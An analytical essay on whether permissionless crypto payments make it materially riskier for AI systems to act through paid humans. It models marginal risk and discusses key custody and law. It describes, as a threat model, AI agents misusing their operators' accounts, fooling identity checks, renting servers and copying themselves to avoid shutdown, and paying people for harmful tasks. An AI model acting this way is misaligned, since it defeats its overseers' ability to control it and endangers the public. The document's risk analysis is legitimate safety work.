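# Permissionless Payments and the Risk of AI Acting Through Paid Humans

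## How an AI could pay a person, and what makes a payment system permissionless

A permissionless payment system is one that anyone can use without an institution opening an account for them. The main examples are public blockchains such as Bitcoin and Ethereum, which are ledgers shared by thousands of computers. Whoever holds the right secret number can move funds on them. Banks and card networks are account-based, so an institution holds each account and can turn a customer away, block a payment or sometimes reverse one. Software can use both kinds of system, or "rail". The difference matters to the study of AI risk because an AI system with no body can still get things done in the physical world by paying people to do them. A rail that doesn't require the payer to be identified might make that easier, though how much easier is an open question.

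The idea of an AI acting through paid people is older than cryptocurrency. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described it in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He was answering the objection that a very fast mind poses no great threat because it can act only as fast as human hands work for it. In his scenario, the AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that synthesise to order, and finds at least one person online who "can be paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story" into mixing the vials that arrive. The mixture becomes a primitive molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. Yudkowsky guessed that the whole sequence would take about a week. He offered it only as one imaginable path, and he warned in the same chapter that people tend to find a story more probable as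 it gains detail, even though each added detail makes it less probable.

The sketch does not depend on cryptocurrency. The Korean translation of Yudkowsky's draft (2006) gives the draft's date as 31 August 2006, more than two years before the Bitcoin network started in January 2009. Payment is also only one of his ways to get the vials mixed, and blackmail and a cover story need no money. The laboratories presumably want to be paid too, but Yudkowsky does not mention how. His general rule is "If one path is blocked, you choose another". The case against permissionless payment systems therefore has to be that they make hiring people easier, or make it harder to stop, for at least some AI systems, not that they make it possible. Judging that case requires looking at what happens when a small sum moves.

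### Paying $25 by card

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can browse the web, write messages and operate other software. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. Suppose an agent needs a photograph of a particular building, and someone nearby will take it for $25. The usual way to arrange this is through an odd-jobs website that accepts card payments.

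The agent first needs a card, but banks open accounts for people and companies, not programs, so the operator opens the account. The bank then runs an identity check (the "know your customer" procedure), which US rules require. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, explain that banks use what they learn to halt payments to or from customers they consider dangerous. The bank therefore has the operator's name on file, and has had a chance to turn the operator down, before the agent spends any money. The check doesn't show whether a person or a program will later enter the card number.

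The job site then opens an account for the operator, stores the card and can reject the posting. When the agent books the photographer, the site's payment processor sends a request over the card network to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it within seconds. The processor, the network and the bank can each stop the charge, commonly because a fraud model rates it as risky. If the charge goes through, the site typically holds the money until the photograph arrives, takes its fee and sends the rest to the photographer's bank account. The photographer must also have passed an identity check at their bank, and often one with the site's payment firm.

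The photographer, meanwhile, learns very little about the payer beyond a username and perhaps a first name. The institutions hold the names, so an investigator with legal authority could trace the photograph to the operator by asking the site and then the bank, but the photographer alone could not.

For a while after the payout, the operator can still tell the bank that the charge was fraudulent or that the picture never came. The bank can then take the money back from the site, which has to decide whether to try to recover it from the photographer.

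### Paying the same $25 in stablecoins

On a blockchain, the agent starts by generating a private key, the secret number that authorises payments from one address. On Ethereum the key is a random 256-bit number, which allows about 10^77 possible keys, so two parties have no realistic chance of generating the same one. A fixed calculation, which nobody can feasibly reverse, turns the private key into a public key. The address is the last 20 bytes of a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of the public key. A laptop can do all this offline in under a second, and nobody has to approve it because nobody else takes part. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from an academic research consortium, lists the ability to create accounts and move funds without registration or identification among the features of cryptocurrency that bear directly on AI.

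A wallet is software that stores private keys and signs payments. If the wallet runs on the agent's machine, only the agent and whoever controls that machine can spend the funds. Many people instead use a custodial wallet, where a company keeps the keys and can check identities and refuse payments, much as a bank does.

A new address holds no tokens, so somebody has to send it some. The sender could be the operator, who might buy tokens on an exchange that sells them for ordinary money and checks its customers' identities, or anyone else who already has some. The agent usually also needs a little of the network's own currency to pay the transaction fee. For a job priced in dollars, the natural token is a stablecoin, whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar. The best known are Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT.

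The photographer also creates an address and sends it to the agent. The agent's wallet signs a short instruction to move 25 USDC from its address to the photographer's and sends it to the network, where one of the computers that take turns extending the ledger adds it to the next block. USDC is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds funds and releases them when its coded conditions are met. The program checks that the sender has 25 tokens and that neither address is on the issuer's deny-list, then updates the two balances. Neither party has had to give a name, but anyone can see that one address paid another $25, and when.

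Without the job site, nobody settles whether the agent pays first or the photographer delivers first. If the agent pays first, the photographer can keep the money without taking the picture, and if the photographer delivers first, the agent can refuse to pay. A second smart contract can act as escrow, locking up the $25 and releasing it on delivery. Marino and Juels describe this as effectively guaranteeing payment for goods and services delivered, but the guarantee is weaker for a photograph because the contract cannot check what a picture shows. It depends on an oracle, a service that feeds it data from outside the blockchain, and Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can confirm where data came from but not whether it is correct. Escrow is better suited to deliveries that a machine can check. Allen and colleagues give the example of SingularityNET, a market for AI services where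 a smart contract releases the buyer's payment only once the seller has delivered. Someone both sides accept would have to judge whether a photograph shows the right building, and for $25 two strangers would probably skip the judge and take the risk.

The photographer now has 25 tokens but probably needs dollars for expenses such as rent. An off-ramp is a service or person that exchanges tokens for ordinary money. The most obvious one is an exchange, which checks the photographer's identity and can refuse service. The exchange learns the photographer's name and sees the address the tokens came from, but that address doesn't by itself identify the payer. If the photographer spends the tokens directly, no exchange collects this information. The agent has no bank it can ask to reverse the payment, so it gets its money back only if the photographer chooses to return it.

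### Three properties in one word

"Permissionless" covers three properties that the example separates: opening an address requires no proof of identity, no intermediary can refuse a payment, and nobody can reverse one. Marino and Juels use a different division: sovereignty, immutability, pseudonymity and trustless transactions. Payment methods differ in which of the first three properties they have.

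| Way of paying | Identity check to start? | Can an intermediary refuse? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank card | Yes | Yes: bank, network, processor or site | Yes, through a dispute |
| Stablecoin in a custodial wallet | Usually | Yes: the wallet company or the issuer | Payer cannot; issuer may freeze or confiscate |
| Stablecoin, payer holds the key | No | Partly: the issuer can block listed addresses | Payer cannot; issuer may freeze or confiscate |
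| Bitcoin or ether, payer holds the key | No | No single party can | No |
| Cash, hand to hand | No | No | No |

Cash has had all three properties for centuries, but someone has to hand it over in person, which an AI cannot do for itself.

Anyone can start using a dollar stablecoin without proving their identity. The issuer checks the customers who buy from it or redeem with it directly, but everyone else can receive and send the token from an address that nobody vetted. The issuer can still block payments, however. Marino and Juels note that stablecoin contracts let issuers deny-list addresses and freeze or confiscate funds, and Allen and colleagues report that Circle and Tether do freeze tokens when sanctions call for it. Marino and Juels also write that blockchain accounts "generally cannot be frozen", which is about right for bitcoin and ether, because halting a transfer would require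 control over most of the network. That statement is least accurate for stablecoins, which an agent would be most likely to use, since Allen and colleagues find that the payments agents make over the newest protocols are overwhelmingly in stablecoins.

Stablecoin payments are only partly permissionless, but they are still much less restricted than card payments. A bank approves each card payment before it happens. A stablecoin issuer lets every transfer through unless one of the addresses is already on its blocklist. It has no particular reason to list an address that was created this morning and has moved $25, so the blocklist affects addresses that have already drawn attention.

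Finality, meaning that a payment cannot be undone, is less obviously an advantage to the AI. It helps the hired person, who need not worry that the payer used a stolen card and that the payment will be reversed weeks later, but it leaves the payer with the risk. Marino and Juels describe an autonomous agent, Lobstar Wilde, that set out to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency and sent tokens worth $450,000. A bank can sometimes recall a mistaken transfer at the operator's request, but on a blockchain the operator can only ask the recipient to return the money. An issuer's power to confiscate tokens does not help much either, because it serves courts and sanctions offices and gives a dissatisfied payer no right to a refund.

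Each property therefore matters to different AI systems. An agent whose operator has a bank account in good standing gains almost nothing from skipping the identity check. An AI that no person or organisation controls gains a great deal, because no bank would knowingly take it as a customer. Freedom from refusal matters only once somebody is trying to stop the payments.

### Wallets, cards and x402

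Developers no longer have to build these payment tools from scratch. Marino and Juels list existing ones for both cryptocurrency and account-based payments. Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, offers AgentKit, which lets an agent manage a wallet and put smart contracts on a blockchain. For account-based payments, companies including Stripe, Visa and Mastercard are working to give agents access to money, and several products already let an agent buy things for a consumer over existing payment networks or from an ordinary bank account. Google and a group of payment companies have introduced the Agent Payments Protocol, a common format for purchases by agents that also covers stablecoins.

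x402, which Coinbase announced in May 2025, is the permissionless payment protocol that comes up most often. CryptoSlate's *Coinbase reveals x402 protocol to enable on-chain payments via HTTP* described it as a way for autonomous agents to pay for data and services without human intervention. Web servers answer requests with status codes, such as 404 for "not found", and x402 uses code 402, "Payment Required", which has long been in the standard but which hardly anyone used. According to *x402 payments*, a guide from Coinbase's own blockchain, Base, the agent requests a resource and the server replies with code 402 and a header giving the price, token and network. The agent then signs a stablecoin payment and repeats the request with the payment attached, and the server sends the resource. According to Cloudflare's *x402* documentation, the client needs no account or API key (a password that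 identifies a paying customer to a service). Stablecoin Insider's *x402 protocol* notes that the protocol does not cover refunds or disputes.

Sellers of these systems say that agents need them. Fachler, writing for the foundation behind the Stellar blockchain, argues that an agent's autonomy usually ends at the point of payment, because a person has to enter billing details or set up a subscription beforehand. This is true only of the first purchase, since the agent can keep spending once its operator has entered the card details. Circle, which has a commercial interest as the issuer of USDC, adds that cards carry high fixed fees and settle slowly. The fees are a real problem for a payment of a tenth of a cent but hardly matter for one of $25.

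Although their research consortium has partners in the cryptocurrency industry, Allen and colleagues reject the claim that automatic payment requires a blockchain. They write that agents can use centralised financial systems through software and already do. In their view, a blockchain can add neutrality, meaning that the network treats a transfer from an AI like a transfer from anyone else.

x402 is also of limited use for hiring people, because it pays web servers. An agent could use it to buy a photograph from a site that sells errands by the request, but the site would then be an intermediary that could refuse the job and would have to find and pay someone to do it. To pay the photographer directly, the agent needs only a wallet and the photographer's wallet address. Allen and colleagues point out that holding a wallet still does not put an agent beyond human control, since its operator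 can switch off the machine it runs on.

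## What would count as a material increase in risk

An AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can pay a photographer $25, but so can an agent with its operator's card. Showing that an AI could hire someone with cryptocurrency therefore doesn't show that cryptocurrency makes the AI more dangerous. The useful comparison is between the world as it is, with permissionless rails, and the same world without them. In both, AI systems are equally capable, people are equally willing to do odd jobs, and banks, cards, cash and accomplices still exist. Only harm that happens in the first world and not in the second can be attributed to the rails.

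Risk researchers call this kind of difference marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a difference in risk relative to a baseline, whereas absolute risk is the total. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) expresses it as the risk with the new system minus the risk with the reference system. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to AI models that anyone can download. It found that, for most kinds of misuse, past studies did not clearly show what such models add to what a wrongdoer could already do with a closed model or a web search.

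Work on AI and cryptocurrency has a similar gap. Marino and Juels write that the harms they describe "do not arise" when agents get access to ordinary currency. They concede that off-ramps and stablecoin controls would make those harms milder, but they don't ask what an AI determined to pay someone would do without cryptocurrency. They respond to the objection that these are old blockchain harms with a new perpetrator by comparing an AI with a human on the same payment rail, whereas the comparison here is between the same AI on different rails. Allen and colleagues see a matching gap in the evidence on benefits. They say the cryptocurrency industry has so far mostly shown that its rails work, and they want it to show in numbers what those rails offer agents over centralised payments.

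Williams and colleagues report that Meta's safety framework applies a stricter test, treating a model as critical only if some threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. Permissionless payment rails would almost never meet that standard, since Yudkowsky's scenario predates Bitcoin. But a rail can make harm more likely without being necessary for it, so it makes more sense to compare the probability of harm with and without the rail.

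### The steps to harm

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe risk modelling as two jobs: mapping the causal path from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each path is. For an AI acting through a hired person, the path has five steps:

1. The AI has a harmful aim, whether its own or one that somebody gave it.
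2. It gets funds.
3. It can send them to another person.
4. It finds someone willing to do the task.
5. The act succeeds before anyone stops it.

A payment rail most directly affects step 3. Let *c* be the chance that the crypto route lets the AI pay, and *s* the chance that some substitute route does. A substitute route is any way to pay or recruit people that avoids permissionless rails, such as the operator's bank account, a stolen card, a front company or a human helper. Let *q* be the chance that all the other steps succeed.

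Without permissionless rails, the chance of harm is q·s. With them, the AI fails to pay only if both routes fail. If the two routes are independent, that happens with probability (1−c)·(1−s), so the chance of harm becomes q·[1 − (1−c)·(1−s)]. Subtracting q·s gives the added risk:

added risk = q·c·(1−s)

Dividing that by q·s gives the relative increase:

relative increase = c·(1−s)/s

The rail adds risk only when it works and every substitute fails. The invented numbers below show how much this matters. Here c is 0.6 and q is 1%, the product of the chances of a harmful aim (10%), funds (50%), a willing person (50%) and success (40%).

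| | Substitutes usually work (s = 0.9) | Substitutes usually fail (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm without permissionless rails | 0.90% | 0.20% |
| Chance of harm with them | 0.96% | 0.68% |
| Added risk | 0.06 percentage points | 0.48 percentage points |
| Relative increase | about 7% | 240% |

The crypto route is equally good in both columns, and the answer changes because the alternatives differ in quality. Evidence that agents can use wallets therefore does much less to establish a material increase in risk than it seems to.

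The relative increase doesn't depend on q, which helps because nobody has a good estimate of q. Williams and colleagues argue that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on context for absolute risk to be measured well, but that comparisons can still be meaningful. However, if the original risk is almost zero, 240% of it is still almost zero. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also warns that numerical risk scores can create a false sense of precision. The numbers here are useful only for seeing which quantities matter.

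Counting every route that exists in principle can easily make s too high. Williams and colleagues discuss a similar mistake by AI companies, some of which reserve the right to relax their safeguards once a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Doing so leaves the total risk from misuse unchanged only if wrongdoers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. The same conditions apply to payment routes. A substitute counts towards s only if the AI would find it and could use it without too much trouble. The formula also has no term for routes used in combination, for example if an AI buys tokens with its operator's card and uses them to pay someone it could not pay with the card.

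### One skilled AI may master both routes

The formula assumes that success on one route is unrelated to success on the other. This is probably false, because an AI that can manage a wallet, write convincing messages and recover from errors is also better able to get an ordinary account through persuasion.

Without that assumption, the added risk is q times the chance that crypto works and the substitutes fail. The values of c and s don't determine that chance, but they limit it to between c − s (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of c and 1 − s. If substitutes are good (c = 0.6, s = 0.9), the relative increase is between 0% and 11%, so correlation can eliminate it. If they are poor (s = 0.2, with c unchanged), the increase is between 200% and 300%, so it is large whatever the correlation.

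Suppose half of all AIs are skilled and half are clumsy. The skilled ones can always find a substitute and can use crypto 90% of the time. The clumsy ones can find a substitute 80% of the time and can use crypto 30% of the time. The averages are still 0.9 and 0.6, but the skilled AIs gain nothing from crypto, and the clumsy ones gain access in 6% of cases (0.3 × 0.2). The relative increase in access falls from about 7% to about 3%. Even that is probably too high, because all the extra access goes to the clumsy AIs, which are also less likely to find a willing person and complete the job.

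Success with a bank and success with crypto can also be negatively correlated. A lack of legal identity can prevent even a skilled AI from using a bank, but it doesn't prevent the AI from using a blockchain, so crypto may work in just the situations where the bank does not.

### The rail may change the other steps

The formula also uses the same q for both routes, which assumes that the chance of finding a willing person and getting away with it doesn't depend on how the AI pays. Marino and Juels give reasons to doubt this. They argue that criminals tend not to trust one another and can't sue if they aren't paid, so a smart contract that pays automatically could attract collaborators who would otherwise stay away. They add that a bounty held in such a contract might keep attracting takers after its creator has been shut down. On the other hand, a public ledger leaves a record for investigators,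 and some people will turn down a job that pays in tokens.

Small differences in q can outweigh the difference in access. Suppose again that s = 0.9 and c = 0.6, but that the other steps succeed 1.2% of the time when the AI pays in crypto and 1% of the time otherwise. An AI with both routes picks the better one. AIs that could not otherwise have paid add 0.07 percentage points of risk, and AIs that could have paid anyway add another 0.11 because they now succeed more often. Together they raise the risk by 20%, compared with 7% when q is the same for both routes.

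If paying in crypto instead lowers the chance of success to 0.8%, the effect on total risk depends on when the AI uses it. An AI that uses crypto only when it has no other way to pay still adds a little risk. One that uses crypto whenever it can, perhaps because a wallet takes less effort to set up than a bank account, lowers the total from 0.90% to 0.84%. Permissionless rails could therefore, in principle, make the world slightly safer by drawing careless AIs to a route where they are easier to catch. That benefit is too uncertain to rely on, but it takes evidence to determine whether the rails raise or lower risk.

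### Access and scale

The discussion so far has been about access, meaning whether an AI can pay someone at all. Scale is how many people it can pay, how often and how quickly. A payment rail could increase the number of people an AI hires even if the AI could already pay people without it.

Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI models. A second capable model may add little risk if a terrorist needs only one and already has it, but bad medical advice does more harm with each additional person exposed, whatever other models are already doing. In an example from Ziosi and colleagues, AI reduces the skill and time needed for a ransomware campaign, which raises both the number of attacks and the share that succeed.

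Suppose each hired job has a 1% chance of ending in serious harm and an AI can always pay by some route. The chance of at least one serious harm is about 10% with 10 jobs and about 63% with 100. The risk grows more than sixfold, even though s is 1 and the formula gives an added risk of zero.

The 63% assumes that the jobs are independent. If they all trace back to one account or address, the first failure may expose the rest, and the true figure is lower. A permissionless rail might help the AI most in keeping the jobs separate, because software can create a thousand new addresses as easily as one, while a fraud model would likely flag a thousand payouts from one new card account. But the AI still has to find, instruct and check on each person it hires, and if that is what limits it, a better way to pay changes little. Scale matters much more for harms that accumulate, such as harassment,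 than for a plan that needs a single courier.

### Three cases

A single value of s for all AI systems would average over very different situations. Three cases are worth separating.

In the simplest case, an AI spends within its operator's permission and can use whatever accounts the operator provides, whether the operator is honest or a criminal. For most operators s is close to 1, and permissionless rails add hardly any access. The exceptions are operators whom banks refuse to serve, such as people under sanctions. They do gain from cryptocurrency, but they would gain about as much without an AI.

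The next case is an AI that misuses its operator's accounts. The operator has given it a card, a payroll login or a company wallet for ordinary work, and it pays people for purposes the operator would not approve. It can use the operator's name and credit, and the bank has already checked the operator's identity. So s starts high, reduced mainly by spending limits and by whoever reads the statements.

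The third case is an AI without an operator, one that no person or organisation controls. It has no account to inherit and no legal identity with which to open one, so it must deceive an identity check, steal access or persuade a human to pay on its behalf. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes a test of whether an agent can fool a simple identity check, and describes that ability as crucial for rogue agents seeking access to traditional finance. This suggests a lower s but does not support a figure as exact as 0.2. A willing accomplice would raise s a great deal, though how easily an AI could find one is a separate empirical question.

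The largest gap in s is therefore probably between the AI that misuses accounts and the AI that has no operator. The first two cases share the same accounts and differ mostly in supervision, but an AI without an operator loses those accounts. Allen and colleagues list avoiding the "human-ownership model" of traditional finance as one attraction of cryptocurrency for agents. Cryptocurrency may be the only way for an AI without an owner to hold money in its own right.

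A larger relative increase in risk can be a smaller absolute increase. An AI without an operator has to keep itself running, on computers that somebody pays for, before it can hire anyone. If that lowers its q tenfold, to 0.1%, then with s at 0.2 the rail adds 0.048 percentage points, a 240% increase. That is slightly less than the 0.06 points it adds for an AI that misuses accounts, with q at 1% and s at 0.9.

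An AI can also move from one case to another. Once an operator notices odd payments and cancels the card, s drops sharply. But the AI can keep paying people if it has already moved tokens to an address whose private key the operator does not have, and if a copy of it is still running somewhere. So for an AI that misuses accounts, most of the risk that a permissionless rail adds may come after discovery, and an estimate based on the AI's first purchase would miss it.

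### A small addition to a large total

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects to this kind of comparison, arguing that talk of marginal risk in AI development justifies unacceptable risk-taking. The formula can illustrate the danger. Suppose banks and card companies make it much easier for any AI to pay people, so that s rises from 0.2 to 0.9. With q at 1% and c at 0.6, the total chance of harm rises from 0.68% to 0.96%. But the relative increase due to crypto falls from 240% to 7%, so someone watching only the marginal figure would think the problem was going away.

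Ziosi and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" pattern, where the baseline keeps rising and nobody notices the total increase in risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. For payments, a fixed baseline would be the routes that existed before companies built payment tools for agents. Today's routes are the right baseline for measuring what permissionless rails add now, but not for judging whether AI payments as a whole have become more dangerous.

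Marginal risk can also mislead when causes overlap. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who has worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the illness. Similarly, with s at 0.9, abolishing permissionless rails would remove 0.06 of the 0.96 percentage points of risk, and abolishing every substitute would remove 0.36. The remaining 0.54 points come from AIs that could use either route, so only closing both would stop them. A low marginal figure for crypto therefore means that restricting it alone would achieve little, even though AIs could still use it to do harm.

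### Any harm and catastrophe

Safety engineers usually measure risk by severity as well as likelihood, and permissionless payments could affect minor and catastrophic harms differently. Paying a stranger to vandalise a car takes little money or skill, so easier payment might well lead to more of it. A catastrophe, meaning something on the scale of mass death, probably requires rare expertise or materials that anonymous payment doesn't make much easier to get. An AI able to organise one could probably also find another way to pay. A large increase in petty harms would therefore be weak evidence that a catastrophe had become more likely.

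A small increase in probability can still be material if the catastrophe is severe enough. If the yearly chance of an event that kills 100 million people rises from one in a million to two in a million, the expected toll rises by 100 deaths a year. That is a serious increase, but nobody could detect it from records of past incidents.

Some industries have set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Under limits like these, whether a 240% increase is material depends on the starting risk. It raises a risk of 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 3 million, which is still broadly acceptable, but it raises a risk of 1 in 2 million above the broadly acceptable range. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do and use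 these as a proxy for risk. There is no agreed limit for harm done through hired people.

"Material" therefore needs a looser meaning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, looks for risks where a model is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". By that standard, permissionless payments matter if they let an AI pay people when it probably could not otherwise, or if they noticeably increase how many people it can hire or how long it can keep hiring them. The other steps must also be likely enough for the extra payments to lead to harm. An AI without an operator is the most likely to gain the ability to pay people at all, while an AI misusing its operator's accounts could become able to hire noticeably more people or keep hiring them for noticeably longer.

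## The argument that cryptocurrency gives an AI purchasing power of its own

Permissionless payment systems add most to the risk if an AI without an operator can hold and spend money by itself. Marino and Juels argue that it can, and that this leads to harms that ordinary money does not produce. Their 2025 position paper, since revised, starts from four properties of blockchains. Sovereignty means no central authority can refuse a transaction, and immutability means both payments and programs are permanent. Pseudonymity means the ledger shows addresses instead of names, and trustless transactions are exchanges that code carries out.

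Marino and Juels derive three "vectors" of harm from these properties. Sovereignty and immutability produce autonomy, meaning people may be unable to stop an AI from paying for harmful things or to undo the payments. Pseudonymity produces anonymity, because investigators may not be able to connect an address to the AI behind it, or even notice that an AI is involved. Trustless transactions produce automaticity, meaning a program can both offer payment and deliver it, which makes it easier to recruit collaborators and suppliers. Their running example is an AI that writes a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can take down the contract or find its author, and the AI uses the proceeds to offer a bounty for a crime.

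The argument depends on two further premises. One is that some AI systems will do harm, through error, misuse or goals their developers did not intend. The other is that these harms "do not arise" when the AI has ordinary currency. Marino and Juels expect that some agents could learn to use cryptocurrency without anyone giving them the tools, so the argument does not depend on developers providing wallets.

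Besides the gaps at off-ramps and in stablecoins, they concede that Ethereum's ledger has been rolled back at least once and that some smart contracts contain an "escape hatch" for stopping them. They also accept that people may have exaggerated the danger from AI, or that alignment research may remove it. They answer the complaint that blockchain crime is nothing new by arguing that AI agents operate at greater scale, make mistakes and may seek resources as a step towards other goals.

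The complaint predates Bitcoin. David Chaum proposed anonymous electronic cash in 1982, and a decade later von Solms and Naccache pointed out that it would let kidnappers collect a ransom untraceably. As Juels, Kosba and Shi recount in *The Ring of Gyges* (2016), designers responded with systems in which a trusted party could link a payment to a person, because users identified themselves when they withdrew the cash. Bitcoin doesn't require users to identify themselves, so payments can't be linked to them this way.

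### Who holds the key

Allen and colleagues explain that owning a bitcoin just means being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the blockchain. The network checks only the signature. It follows that a program with the private key can do everything with the money that a person could. Whether a particular AI has the key, and whether anyone else has it too, depends on how someone set up the system.

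Many "agent wallets" keep the key away from the agent. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, a service for developers who want software to sign payments but consider it unsafe to keep the key in the agent's own process. Turnkey stores the key in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that the rest of the machine cannot read. The agent sends a request, a rule-checker compares it with the developer's limits, and the sealed part signs only if the request passes.

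*AESP* (2026) proposes a similar design, in which the agent can request certain operations but not perform them. The signing module does not sign data it cannot interpret, and sends such requests for review. The design works only if the agent cannot tamper with the module or the record of what it has spent. An agent that could reset its spending counter would have no effective limit, so the design requires storage that the agent cannot write to.

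Other agents do have the key, but it belongs to a user. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of blockchain agents, notes that trading and similar tasks often require access to the user's private keys. It distinguishes agents that answer questions, agents that follow instructions such as "swap 1 ETH for USDC", and agents that pursue a goal over many steps, and it describes the last group as still largely experimental. An agent with a user's key can misspend the money, but the user can also use that key to move the money out of the agent's reach.

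A developer can also seal the key so that only the agent can use it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents whose owners have died, describes agents that generate their keys inside a trusted execution environment, so that even the person who deployed them cannot extract the keys or sign for them. This comes closest to an AI with money of its own, but it still requires trusting the chip. Allen and colleagues warn that the manufacturer might have kept a copy of the secret and that the hardware may be open to attack.

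| Where the key is | Who can spend the money | How a human can stop the spending |
|---|---|---|
| With a signing service | The agent, within set limits | Change the limits or end the service |
| In a file on the operator's machine | The agent, the operator and anyone who copies the file | Move the money or switch off the machine |
| In a file on a machine the agent rents | The agent, and the host if it finds the file | The host can shut down the machine |
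| Sealed in a chip | The agent's code only | Switch off the machine, leaving the money where it is |

In all four arrangements, the key is separate from the AI model. A copy of the agent without access to the key has no money, and two copies with access to it share one balance. So "the AI has $500" means that some running program can currently get a signature for $500. This is less secure than a person's access to a bank account, because an agent that loses its only key loses the money permanently, while a person who forgets a password can take a passport to a branch.

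Controlling cryptocurrency is also not enough to give an AI purchasing power. Allen and colleagues say it is consistent for people to value a bitcoin because whoever receives one can pass it on. That explains how a token can have value, but whether the photographer wants one depends on what the photographer can do with it.

### Spending money without owning it in law

Courts in several common-law countries have held that digital assets are property, though they disagree about what kind, and scholars have criticised the position (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The law firm Mishcon de Reya, discussing the UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, lists exclusive control as one of the characteristics of property and says that holding the keys to a private wallet provides it. The firm compares this to physical possession of a bicycle, which lets one person stop others from riding it.

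An AI can possess cryptocurrency in that sense but cannot legally own it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports the law firm Gamma Law's view that an AI wallet cannot own property, take on obligations or bear liability under current US law. A court cannot order software to pay damages, so it has to find a user, developer, platform operator or other legal person to hold responsible.

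The law does not recognise an AI as an owner, but this matters little to the risk, because an agent that holds the key to a wallet can spend the money in it. If the money came from an operator, the operator presumably still owns it, and if the agent stole it, the victim does, but neither can spend it without the key. A burglar can likewise spend stolen banknotes without owning them. A photographer hired by the agent does not ask for proof of ownership before accepting payment.

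The law has more effect when there is an operator to pursue, because an operator who faces a lawsuit or prosecution has a reason to supervise the agent, set limits and keep a copy of the key. Allen and colleagues point out that US financial regulation works mainly through businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency, not through ordinary users. Guidance from 2013 drew that line, and guidance from 2019 extended the regulated group to services that mix users' funds to hide their origin. An agent that pays people directly from its own wallet may have no such business behind it, and Allen and colleagues consider it unclear against whom the rules could then be enforced.

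Having no legal standing also puts the AI at a disadvantage. It cannot sue a photographer who takes the money and disappears, and the photographer cannot sue it for an unpaid bill, so each has a reason to avoid the deal. Two humans in the same dispute could threaten to go to small-claims court. Smart contracts are therefore more useful to an AI than to most people, because they pay automatically and so replace part of what courts provide.

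### Can the operator still switch it off?

Allen and colleagues also make the most direct objection to the idea of an independent AI with a wallet, which they list among common misconceptions about AI and cryptocurrency. They think the word "autonomous" misleads people because it has two meanings. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, while execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A wallet provides neither, since it does not make the agent more intelligent and the operator can still switch off the machine. It does allow automation, meaning the agent can pay without asking a human each time, but this does not require a blockchain.

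This is true of an agent on its operator's server. The reply is that an agent with money could rent a different server. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes hypothetical agents that bid for computing power and energy, and pay with cryptocurrency earned by providing services. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines such an agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without needing continued human participation. Once its revenue covers the cost of inference (running the model), storage and other services, it no longer needs a human subsidy. If it can also set up new machines before it loses the old ones, it doesn't depend on any particular host.

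An agent with a balance B, daily costs k and daily income y can run for B/(k − y) days, or indefinitely if its income covers its costs. Suppose it has $450 and costs $15 a day to run. With no income it lasts 30 days, and with $12 a day it lasts 150. Paying $25 for a photograph shortens the first period by less than two days and the second by more than eight. An agent that has to pay for its own servers therefore has less than its full balance to spend on people, and without an income it eventually runs out of money.

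Some of the services an AI would need exist. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a companion to the speculative paper on inheritance, reports that Venice.ai sells inference on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for cryptocurrency and without accounts. That helps an agent that uses such a model, but an agent that runs on a company's closed model depends on that company for every decision it makes, however much money it has. To end that dependence, it would have to steal the model or switch to another one, which might be less capable.

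Allen and colleagues take the prospect seriously elsewhere in the same survey, under the heading "unstoppable autonomous agents". They define these as agents that nobody can shut down, possibly with wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone might deploy one on purpose, or an ordinary service agent might escape its restrictions and copy itself. They worry especially that an AI with almost any goal may find it useful to gather resources and avoid shutdown.

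The two passages are compatible. A wallet does not make an agent independent, but it might let the agent pay for one part of what independence requires. To become independent, the agent would also have to obtain enough money, find a host that will accept it, install a working copy there and transfer the wallet's key, all before anyone intervenes. The evidence that Allen and colleagues cite covers only some of these steps. Pan and colleagues found that existing models could make a live copy of themselves on the same machine. Black and colleagues found that models could do many of the tasks involved in copying themselves to outside servers but could not complete the whole sequence, and struggled in particular with identity verification. Those tests are from 2025, and AI agents have improved greatly since, so the failures are weak evidence about what current systems can do.

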